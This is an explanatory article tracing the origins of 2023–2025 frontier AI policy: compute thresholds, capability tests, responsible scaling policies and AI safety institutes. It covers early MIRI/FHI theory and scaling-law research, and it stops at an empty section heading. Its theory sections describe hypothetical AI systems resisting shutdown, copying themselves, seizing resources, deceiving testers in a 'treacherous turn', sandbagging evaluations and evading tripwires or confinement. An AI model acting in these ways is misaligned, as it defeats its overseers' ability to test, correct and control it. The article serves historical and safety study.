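# Where the ideas in 2023–2025 frontier AI policy came from

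## The four policy ideas and how their origins can be traced

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, government programmes and company commitments aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. Between 2023 and 2025, governments and AI companies adopted four ideas: thresholds that determine which models get scrutiny, tests for dangerous capabilities, company policies that make further scaling conditional on safeguards, and government AI safety institutes. Concern about very capable AI is much older, and people disagree about how much it influenced these policies.

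### What the four ideas are

Training a modern AI model means adjusting billions of numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra duties. President Biden set one at 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), and developers had to report to the US government above it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk. It still recommends training computation as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early.

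The closer look is usually a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it tends to. A model that normally refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the relevant knowledge, and a determined user may be able to extract it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, tested early versions for autonomous replication, a model's ability to obtain money and computing resources and run copies of itself without human help. ARC found those versions ineffective at it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

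A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published commitment to make further training or release depend on what its models can do. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic (2023) issued the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and promised to pause scaling whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures.

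An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened one in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

The four ideas can work as a sequence. A count of operations identifies the models worth testing, the tests show what a model can do, a company's policy sets out what must happen in response to the results, and a public institute runs its own tests so that governments need not rely on the company's claims. But the ideas came separately from different sources, as the main adoptions show.

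| Date | Adopted by | Measure | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Outside testing of GPT-4 for autonomous replication | Capability tests |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | Company policy |
| 30 October 2023 | United States | Executive Order 14110 | Compute threshold |
| 2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | State institute |
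| November 2023 | United States | US AI Safety Institute | State institute |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Company policy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy |
| May 2024 | 16 companies at the Seoul summit | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company policy |
| August 2024 | European Union | AI Act in force, with a threshold of 10^25 operations | Compute threshold |
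| July 2025 | European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Capability tests, company policy |
| September 2025 | California | Senate Bill 53 | Compute threshold, company policy |

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

### Who might have supplied them

Four organisations come up repeatedly in accounts of where these measures came from.

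The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers asked how to give an AI system far more capable than humans goals that people would be content to see it pursue.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, in 2005. Its staff studied risks to humanity as a whole until it closed in 2024, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought their work on risks from AI to a wide readership.

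The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and later became independent. Its researchers work on the rules and institutions that governments and companies could use for advanced AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their paper on thresholds at GovAI.

ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, tested GPT-4 and Claude for autonomous replication and first set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It began inside ARC, became a standalone nonprofit, and is now called METR.

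One common answer is that the policies descend from early theory, meaning the writing of MIRI and FHI up to about 2014 on superintelligence and how people might control it. This is plausible because both institutes worried mainly about an AI system slipping out of human control, and the same worry appears in government documents a decade later. A rival answer is that the policies came from later empirical work, much of it done in or near the AI companies, where people could measure actual language models and report what they did. The British minister Michelle Donelan leaned toward this second view in her foreword to the UK institute's founding paper, where she wrote that the institute would move discussion on "from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical".

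In both answers, the ideas come from the small group of people who study advanced AI. Many of the mechanisms could have come from outside that group. Regulators of dangerous technologies had been setting thresholds and requiring tests for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. A civil servant who had never heard of MIRI could look at such rules and propose something similar for AI. When Anthropic announced its own policy, it compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale.

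### Threats and instruments

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different parts of a policy. A threat model is an account of how harm would come about, such as an AI system evading human control. A policy instrument is the means a rule uses to address a danger, such as a threshold, a test, a published policy or a public body. In road safety, the threat is fatal collisions, and the instruments a legislature might choose include speed limits, driving licences and crash standards for cars. A historian who knew who first warned about collisions would still know little about who invented the speed limit.

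Executive Order 14110 contains both parts. The definitions in section 3 give three examples of dangerous performance: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The reporting duty in section 4 depends on the amount of computation used in training, which has no special connection with deception. An official worried only about biological weapons could have chosen the same measure, and concern about deception alone could have led to inspections instead.

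The other three examples show the same split. OpenAI justified the test of GPT-4 with a theoretical claim that the best plans for most possible objectives involve gaining power, because power is useful for almost anything. The test was part of its red teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming has a longer history in computer security. Anthropic listed autonomy and replication alongside deliberate misuse as sources of catastrophic risk, but loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. British officials made loss of control one of the new institute's four testing priorities, and cited parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety when they described how it would share information.

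A policy's threat model can therefore come from one group of people and its instrument from another, and evidence about the origin of one doesn't establish the origin of the other. The threat models themselves also have more than one source. Governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before anyone trained a language model, and they didn't need a theory of superintelligence to keep worrying when chatbots began answering questions about chemistry. A claim that early theory shaped the policies has to rest mostly on the passages about control, deception and replication.

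### What counts as evidence of descent

Historians rarely have a witness who saw one person take an idea from another, so they have to weigh other evidence. A useful way to weigh it is to ask how likely each piece would be to turn up if no borrowing had taken place. By that measure, explicit credit in the text is the strongest evidence, followed by identical numbers or wording, shared authors or staff, citation, and finally the mere fact that one text came first.

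Explicit credit is strong evidence of influence because writers seldom credit people who gave them nothing. Anthropic wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and its accompanying announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework. Few links in this history have better support, but the acknowledgement doesn't show where ARC Evals got the idea. Credit can also be diplomatic. The same sentence mentions "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States but names nobody in government, which makes the reference too vague to trace. Legal drafters rarely acknowledge intellectual debts, and the sources they do credit are other laws. Biden's order bases its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence. That identifies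 the legal power to demand reports, but not who proposed counting operations.

When a policy doesn't credit a source, a distinctive number or phrase shared with an earlier document can suggest where an idea came from. A round number is weak evidence, since two committees could easily choose the same power of ten. An unusual combination of terms is stronger evidence. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the combined abilities to copy oneself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic linked to a version of the report in its September policy. In November, the UK government listed "autonomously replicating, and adapting to human attempts to intervene" among the abilities its institute would look for. The pairing is close enough to suggest a connection, although the British phrase gives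 adaptation a narrower meaning. The corresponding phrase in Biden's order, "self-replication or propagation", could as easily have come from someone used to thinking about computer worms.

People carry ideas with them when they change jobs or advise someone else's project, so overlapping names are worth recording. Christiano and Barnes both co-wrote the replication report, and Anthropic developed its own replication tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. But such overlap is very common in a field of a few hundred people, many of whom would share a former employer whether or not any idea had passed between them. GovAI is the awkward case because it grew out of FHI. In 2024 its staff wrote a paper about risk thresholds for frontier AI that drew on the practice of other industries, and GovAI's origin in FHI does not make that paper early theory.

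A citation proves that the writer knew of a work, or at least its title. It is stronger evidence of influence when the writer's argument depends on the cited work. OpenAI cited several works for its claim about power-seeking and then gave that claim as a reason for wanting the test, so those works support part of its reasoning. In her foreword, Donelan quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker, as saying that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously, but none of the institute's planned tests depends on the quotation. Good published the remark in 1965, 35 years before MIRI existed, so a worry about superintelligent machines need not have reached a minister through MIRI or FHI.

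An earlier date is the weakest evidence that one policy idea came from another, as the history of US computer export controls shows. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, says that in the 1990s US officials restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which they defined at first as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. This legal threshold for computing power came a generation before the 10^26 rule in Executive Order 14110, but the two rules measured different things. The export rule measured how fast a machine could run, to keep such machines from adversaries, while the 2023 rule measured the total arithmetic that went into a model. The order's separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters was set in operations per second, so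 it more closely resembles the export rule. Showing that it came from the export rule would still require other evidence, such as a drafter who had worked on export controls or a memo that mentioned them.

Dates are least helpful for tracing an idea's origin when events happen close together. Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). That was four days before Biden signed his order, and both governments must have been drafting for weeks. Dates are more useful for refuting claims about origins than for supporting them. The export rule cannot show where the 10^26 figure came from, but it does show that someone had thought of regulating by computing power before AI theorists suggested it.

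Even a well-documented origin does not show whether a policy would have appeared anyway. ARC Evals may have given Anthropic the idea of an RSP, but another group might have supplied a similar one a year later. The European Union and China offer a partial test, since officials there dealt with the same technology in the same years from different legal and political starting points. If they had reached the same policies without contact with the American and British groups, there would be less reason to think those groups were indispensable. Contact is hard to rule out, though. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, but both measure the amount of computation used in training.

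## What MIRI and FHI proposed before 2015

Early on, MIRI and FHI researchers wrote mostly about how to design AI systems. They asked what would happen if someone built one far more capable than people, and which goals its builders could safely give it. They wrote much less about what governments or companies should do, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first opposed regulation altogether.

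### Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make real-world plans and that benefit people without harming them. He expected such a system to rewrite its own code and perhaps pass the human level very quickly. He therefore thought that any safeguard relying on the system's limited intelligence or false beliefs would eventually fail, and that it was prudent to assume nobody could restrain the system by force. Safety then depended on the builders giving the system good goals while they could still change it, and on the system keeping those goals as it improved itself.

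An older argument for expecting rapid self-improvement comes from I. J. Good, the mathematician whom Donelan quoted in 2023. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the argument into a simple equation:

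dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve further. If the system does most of the work on itself, O grows in proportion to I, and growth is exponential as long as R stays constant. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear. Disagreements about the intelligence explosion are therefore largely about R, which nobody in 2014 had a good way to measure.

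*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly believes that it contains a diamond. Giving him box A would fulfil his request but not get him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky thought the system should correct for such mistakes for humanity as a whole and work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the people we would like to be. The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If its predictions became too chaotic, a system early in its development would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

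Yudkowsky thought it was even harder to specify any goal that wouldn't end in disaster. He warned that a system trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. According to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the 2004 version of that proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

### Why a harmless goal might not be safe

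The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose work Bostrom later built on, asked what a capable system would do whatever its goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so by its own measure letting people switch it off is a very bad move. Omohundro predicted that it would resist, and that it would also break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources. Fifteen years later, ARC looked for much the same behaviour when it tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication.

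Omohundro also argued that such systems would pursue their goals consistently. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever without being better off, and anyone who noticed could make money from it. A system able to inspect its own code would find and remove such flaws. In the limit, it would behave as though it were maximising expected utility, which is the average of a numerical score for outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It would protect its scoring of outcomes from tampering, because a future version that scored them differently would do badly by the present scoring. Omohundro allowed for unusual exceptions, including one he credited to Carl Shulman, who later wrote an early paper on AI arms control. In that case, a system might deliberately acquire a taste for retribution, and let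 others see it, to deter attacks.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two claims that people had often conflated. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

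One objection to orthogonality is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Armstrong, who worked at FHI, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Both claims are about what can exist. A developer can't use them to predict which goals a particular training method is likely to produce, which is what someone writing rules for real models would most want to know.

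Bostrom described several limits to instrumental convergence. An agent facing equally powerful rivals might gain nothing by trying to expand, and one that never expects to be offered bets that exploit inconsistencies in its beliefs has little reason to remove them all. But he did not think a modest goal would make a system safe. A system built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32.

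### Controlling a superintelligent system

*Superintelligence* also contains the period's best-known catalogue of control methods. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains Bostrom's control problem as a special case of the principal-agent problem, which arises whenever someone relies on someone else to act for them. An employer can check references and sue for breach of contract, but the builders of a superintelligent system would be relying on something much better at planning than they are.

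Bostrom divided methods of controlling AI into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. He described four kinds of capability control, including confinement, incentive methods and stunting. Confinement, or "boxing", means physically isolating the system and restricting the information that gets out, though the system might still persuade people to release it. Incentive methods place the system where it benefits from cooperating, for example by giving it rewards that its builders control. They work only while the builders keep that control. Stunting means running the system on slow hardware or withholding data, which leaves it dangerous if done too little and useless if done too much.

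The last kind of capability control is the tripwire, which runs diagnostic checks on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts the system down if they find signs of danger. The checks might look for a forbidden action, a sudden rise in ability, or suspicious contents in the system's internal workings. A crude version would be a network socket in an isolated laboratory that leads nowhere and cuts the power if the system tries to use it. Bostrom thought tripwires could give some protection during development, but he doubted they could hold a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any tripwire people devised.

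Yudkowsky had worked out something similar in much more detail in 2001, which he called "controlled ascent". In his example, a program normally made about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, and programmers regularly confirmed that they had looked at the changes. If 50,000 improvements built up without confirmation, the program would stop improving itself and call for help. At 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard and noted that a simple count would miss a few very large improvements. He still recommended it for every self-improving system because it was easy to build.

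Bostrom regarded capability control as temporary at best, since nobody would build a superintelligent system only to keep it confined. Its builders would eventually have to rely on motivation selection. They could write rules or goals directly, give the system modest ambitions (for example, only to answer questions), or start from a system that already had decent motives and make it more intelligent. They could also specify a process for working out the right values and have the system carry it out, as coherent extrapolated volition proposes.

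### The treacherous turn

An obvious way to find out whether motivation selection has worked is to watch how the system behaves. Bostrom argued that this could fail badly. He had already touched on the reason in his 2012 paper, where he imagined a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". The full argument in *Superintelligence*, which he called the treacherous turn, goes roughly as follows:

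1. Developers keep a new system confined and plan to release it if it behaves well.
2. The system has a final goal that they would reject, and it understands their plan.
3. While it is weak, they can shut it down or change its goal if it misbehaves, and either would prevent it from achieving that goal.
4. Behaving well is therefore the best way for it to pursue the bad goal. A system with a good goal would behave well too.
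5. Once the system is too strong to stop, it no longer has this reason to cooperate, and it begins to pursue its goal openly.

The fourth step is the reason good behaviour under test is weak evidence. A test result tells developers something only if safe and unsafe systems would tend to produce different results. In terms of probability, the odds that a system is safe after it passes a test are the odds beforehand multiplied by

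P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe).

Suppose developers think their system has a 50% chance of being safe. If 99% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones would pass a test, a pass raises the probability of safety to about 83%. If unsafe systems would also pass 99% of the time because they know what the testers want, a pass leaves the probability at 50%. Repeating the test doesn't help, because unsafe systems have the same reason to pass each time. Bostrom added that a long run of good experience could increase the danger. If AI systems had so far become more reliable with every improvement in intelligence, people could cite that record as evidence of safety when the pattern was about to break.

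The argument depends on the second step, because a system that cannot model its testers, or cannot keep up a deception, will tend to reveal bad motives, and testing it is worthwhile. The argument also applies less directly to tests of ability than to tests of conduct. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers can ask the model to try, and a success shows that it has the ability, whatever its motives. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Bostrom suggested, a system might deliberately do badly on harder tests to avoid alarming anyone before it was strong enough to act.

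### Decision theory and corrigibility

MIRI responded by looking for designs that people could trust for mathematical reasons, relying less on observed behaviour. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called for theories of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, ways to give it the right goals, and designs that would tolerate their builders' mistakes.

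MIRI also worked on decision theory, because standard accounts of rational choice give odd results for software. Two copies of one program might each have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program that treats the other copy's move as fixed will defect, and so will the other copy, even though the two were certain to make the same choice. MIRI researchers developed theories in which the program reasons as if it were choosing for every copy. They thought such questions would matter for a system that had to predict its own successors.

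In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentive to resist. Their test case was a shutdown button. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down when someone presses the button. It gains 6 by keeping people from pressing it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, the agent gains 5 by getting the button pressed.

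An earlier idea of Armstrong's was to add a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable. If U_N is the score for normal operation and U_S the score for shutting down, the agent receives U_S + c when someone presses the button, with

c = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

In the example, c is 6, and the agent has no reason to influence the button either way. But it has no reason to keep the button working either, or to ensure that any new system it builds will obey one. The 2015 paper found no design that met all of its requirements and left the problem open. A developer who wanted to comply with a rule requiring corrigible AI would therefore have had no working design to use.

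### What the period proposed for governments

In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that legislators should stay out of AI design. He expected them to prefer rules that sounded strict, such as the unbreakable commands in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, over anything that would work. An inspector might be able to confirm that the code contained a required feature, but not that the programmers had understood it. He objected to review boards because the strongest projects would probably know more than the reviewers, and to a ban because it would give the lead to countries or groups that ignored it. He preferred "selective support", his term for speeding up the technology one wanted to arrive first. He thought that test problems and performance measures could help people judge a project, but that informal pressure was better than legal requirements.

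Bostrom turned a similar thought into a general principle, differential technological development, which he introduced in 2002 and applied to AI in *Superintelligence*. The principle is that society should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their exact dates. For AI, this meant working out how to control a superintelligent system before anyone could build one. The principle could guide government research funding, but it doesn't specify any particular law.

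Shulman considered agreements between states in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009). Countries competing to build powerful AI would be tempted to neglect safety. An accident could ruin the winner too, so the rivals would have a common interest in restraint if each could check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the most progress builds it first. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

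In the model's two-team case, each team knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so it scores at most about s − Δ by winning. If it lets the leader win, it scores s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if s is no greater than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), that limit is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the limit to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

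"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports the surprising result that information increases the danger, because only teams that know how close they are can tell whether cutting safety would change who wins. Both findings assume a winner-takes-all race in which safety precautions always slow a team down, so they are a poor guide to industries where several firms can succeed together. Even so, the second is in tension with later policies that ask companies to publish what their models can do.

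Kaj Sotala of MIRI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected the proposals of the period in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2013 MIRI report. They grouped them into measures for society, outside constraints on AI systems, and safer internal designs. The measures for society included review boards for AI research, funding for safety work, international surveillance, and giving up the technology. Most of these were a few paragraphs of argument for and against, far too undeveloped for a legislature to enact. *Advanced AI Governance*, a much later literature review, still found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

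### How close these ideas came to the later instruments

Tripwires are the proposal closest to the capability thresholds in responsible scaling policies. In both cases, developers test a system while they are still building it, and a worrying result interrupts the work. But a tripwire shuts the system down, whereas a capability threshold imposes a duty on the company. Bostrom didn't specify which tests to use or what score should trigger a tripwire. He also didn't say who should be responsible for tripwires, so a project that triggered one could restart the system.

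Early theory did include a measurable quantity, the number of self-improvements in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent. Counting these made sense for the hypothetical program he had in mind, which would create and adjust its own rules one at a time, but developers of GPT-4 had nothing comparable to count. ARC's replication test consisted of particular tasks that an outside group could give to an existing model, which the tripwire had lacked.

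The resemblance is also weak evidence that the idea came from Bostrom. Nuclear reactors have long had systems that shut them down automatically when a reading passes a set limit, and an engineer who had never read Bostrom could have suggested the same for AI. The case for influence is stronger for the threat model. Resisting shutdown, copying oneself to other machines and deceiving one's testers are unusual worries about a product, and Omohundro and Bostrom had described all of them by 2014.

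Like AI safety institutes, the review boards in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would have had outsiders with technical knowledge examine the work. The boards would have reviewed research proposals, as ethics committees review medical trials, whereas the British institute tests the models themselves. The idea of outside review could just as plausibly have come from medical research, and Yudkowsky had rejected such boards for AI in 2001.

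Compute thresholds have a weaker precedent. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that growing computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely, until eventually someone might create it by accident. Bostrom also thought faster hardware was probably bad for safety. Neither proposed a reporting duty or a legal threshold. Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of halting the growth of computing power, writing that anyone who thought it possible should first persuade the whole world to give up nuclear weapons.

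## Scaling research and the first AI governance programmes, 2015–2021

Nobody can enforce a threshold on computing power without measuring it. Researchers at OpenAI, founded in December 2015, and at Google's DeepMind worked out how much computation a training run uses and how this relates to a model's performance. In the same years, a small group of governance researchers, several of them at FHI, began asking whether governments could monitor hardware and whether developers should hold back systems that criminals might use.

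### Counting the computation in a training run

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with improvements in computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded that figure a day later.

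The full analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations used in training directly. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Classifying one image took about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, and learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it. The total is roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. When a publication gave too little detail for a direct count, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. The two methods agree to within 10% for AlexNet, though OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. The threshold of 10^26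 operations in Biden's 2023 order is about 200 million times the amount used to train AlexNet.

OpenAI tracked the computation used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because it thought this number was most likely to reflect how powerful the best models were. Biden's order used the same quantity for its reporting requirement. OpenAI also called computation "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms, the other two drivers of AI progress. It drew no conclusions about regulation, but it urged policymakers to prepare for rapid gains in capability. A later addendum, which extended the data back to 1959, suggested more public funding for academic research.

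The trend was narrow and did not last. OpenAI had picked prominent results that used a lot of computation for their time and were documented well enough to estimate it, so the doubling time described the leading edge of research and was a poor guide to ordinary projects. In a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. Growth did slow, and GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about one and a half times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At the earlier pace, the increase would have been several hundredfold. The method of counting computation nevertheless remained useful.

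### How performance depends on computation

A count of operations is of little interest to a regulator unless it indicates something about the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied that connection. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how surprised it is, on average, by the token that really comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that

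L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C_c is a constant fitted to the data. The equation holds if developers use the computation efficiently, by training a model of the right size on enough text. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by a little over 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%. Returns diminished steadily but predictably over eight orders of magnitude.

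Within broad limits, the design of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Total computation is therefore useful for comparing models from different companies, even when the companies keep the details of their designs secret.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical explanation for the pattern, and six years later *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local empirical models. The loss also has to level off somewhere, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The paper's equations contradicted each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to fail at or before that point, which they thought was many orders of magnitude away. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had trained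 a model called Gopher using 5.76 × 10^23 operations, more than half of the 10^24 estimate.

Loss averages over everything a model reads, which is a more serious limit for policy. The researchers compared it with economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which inventions lie behind it. A model whose loss falls by 11% might have learned enough chemistry to be dangerous, or it might have improved slightly at many harmless things. The equation predicts the same loss in both cases, so only testing the model could show which had happened.

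The contradiction in the equations came from the paper's advice about data, which implied that developers with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. Developers normally lower it as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so it recorded higher losses for smaller amounts of text than models would have reached with a schedule suited to each amount. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this understated how well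 models can do with less text and contributed to the advice to increase size faster than data.

One of Hoffmann's three ways of estimating the best balance was to fit the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it reads. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for reading too little text. Because the two exponents came out similar, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation for a ratio of about 20 to 1. Others have confirmed the roughly equal growth, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though it notes that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality.

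Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

### What made computation usable in a rule

Chinchilla's success was a good argument against regulating models by size. A threshold at 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but missed Chinchilla, the better model. A threshold based on total computation would have treated the two models alike, which is more accurate, but it would still have missed the improvement that came from using the same amount of computation more effectively.

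Computation also has the advantage that developers know it early. They usually know how many chips they'll have and for how long, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, and they can seldom afford to train a very large model twice. A regulator can therefore ask for a report before training begins. The arithmetic is simple: each parameter accounts for about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from it, so

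C ≈ 6ND

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations corresponds to a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on about 18 trillion tokens. This estimate doesn't require testing the finished model, and an official could check it against the developer's chips and electricity use.

But the scaling curve is smooth, with no bend at 10^26 or anywhere else to mark where a model becomes dangerous. Scaling research could justify measuring training computation, but the choice of threshold had to rest on something else. The threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, outperformed a system from three years earlier at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training computation. If such progress continues, a capability that needs a reportable amount of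 computation one year may need far less a few years later.

Neither scaling paper depended on the theory of MIRI or FHI. Their equations came from training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results, which did not require any view about superintelligence. There was some personal contact, since Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, for comments on drafts.

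### Monitoring hardware and preventing misuse

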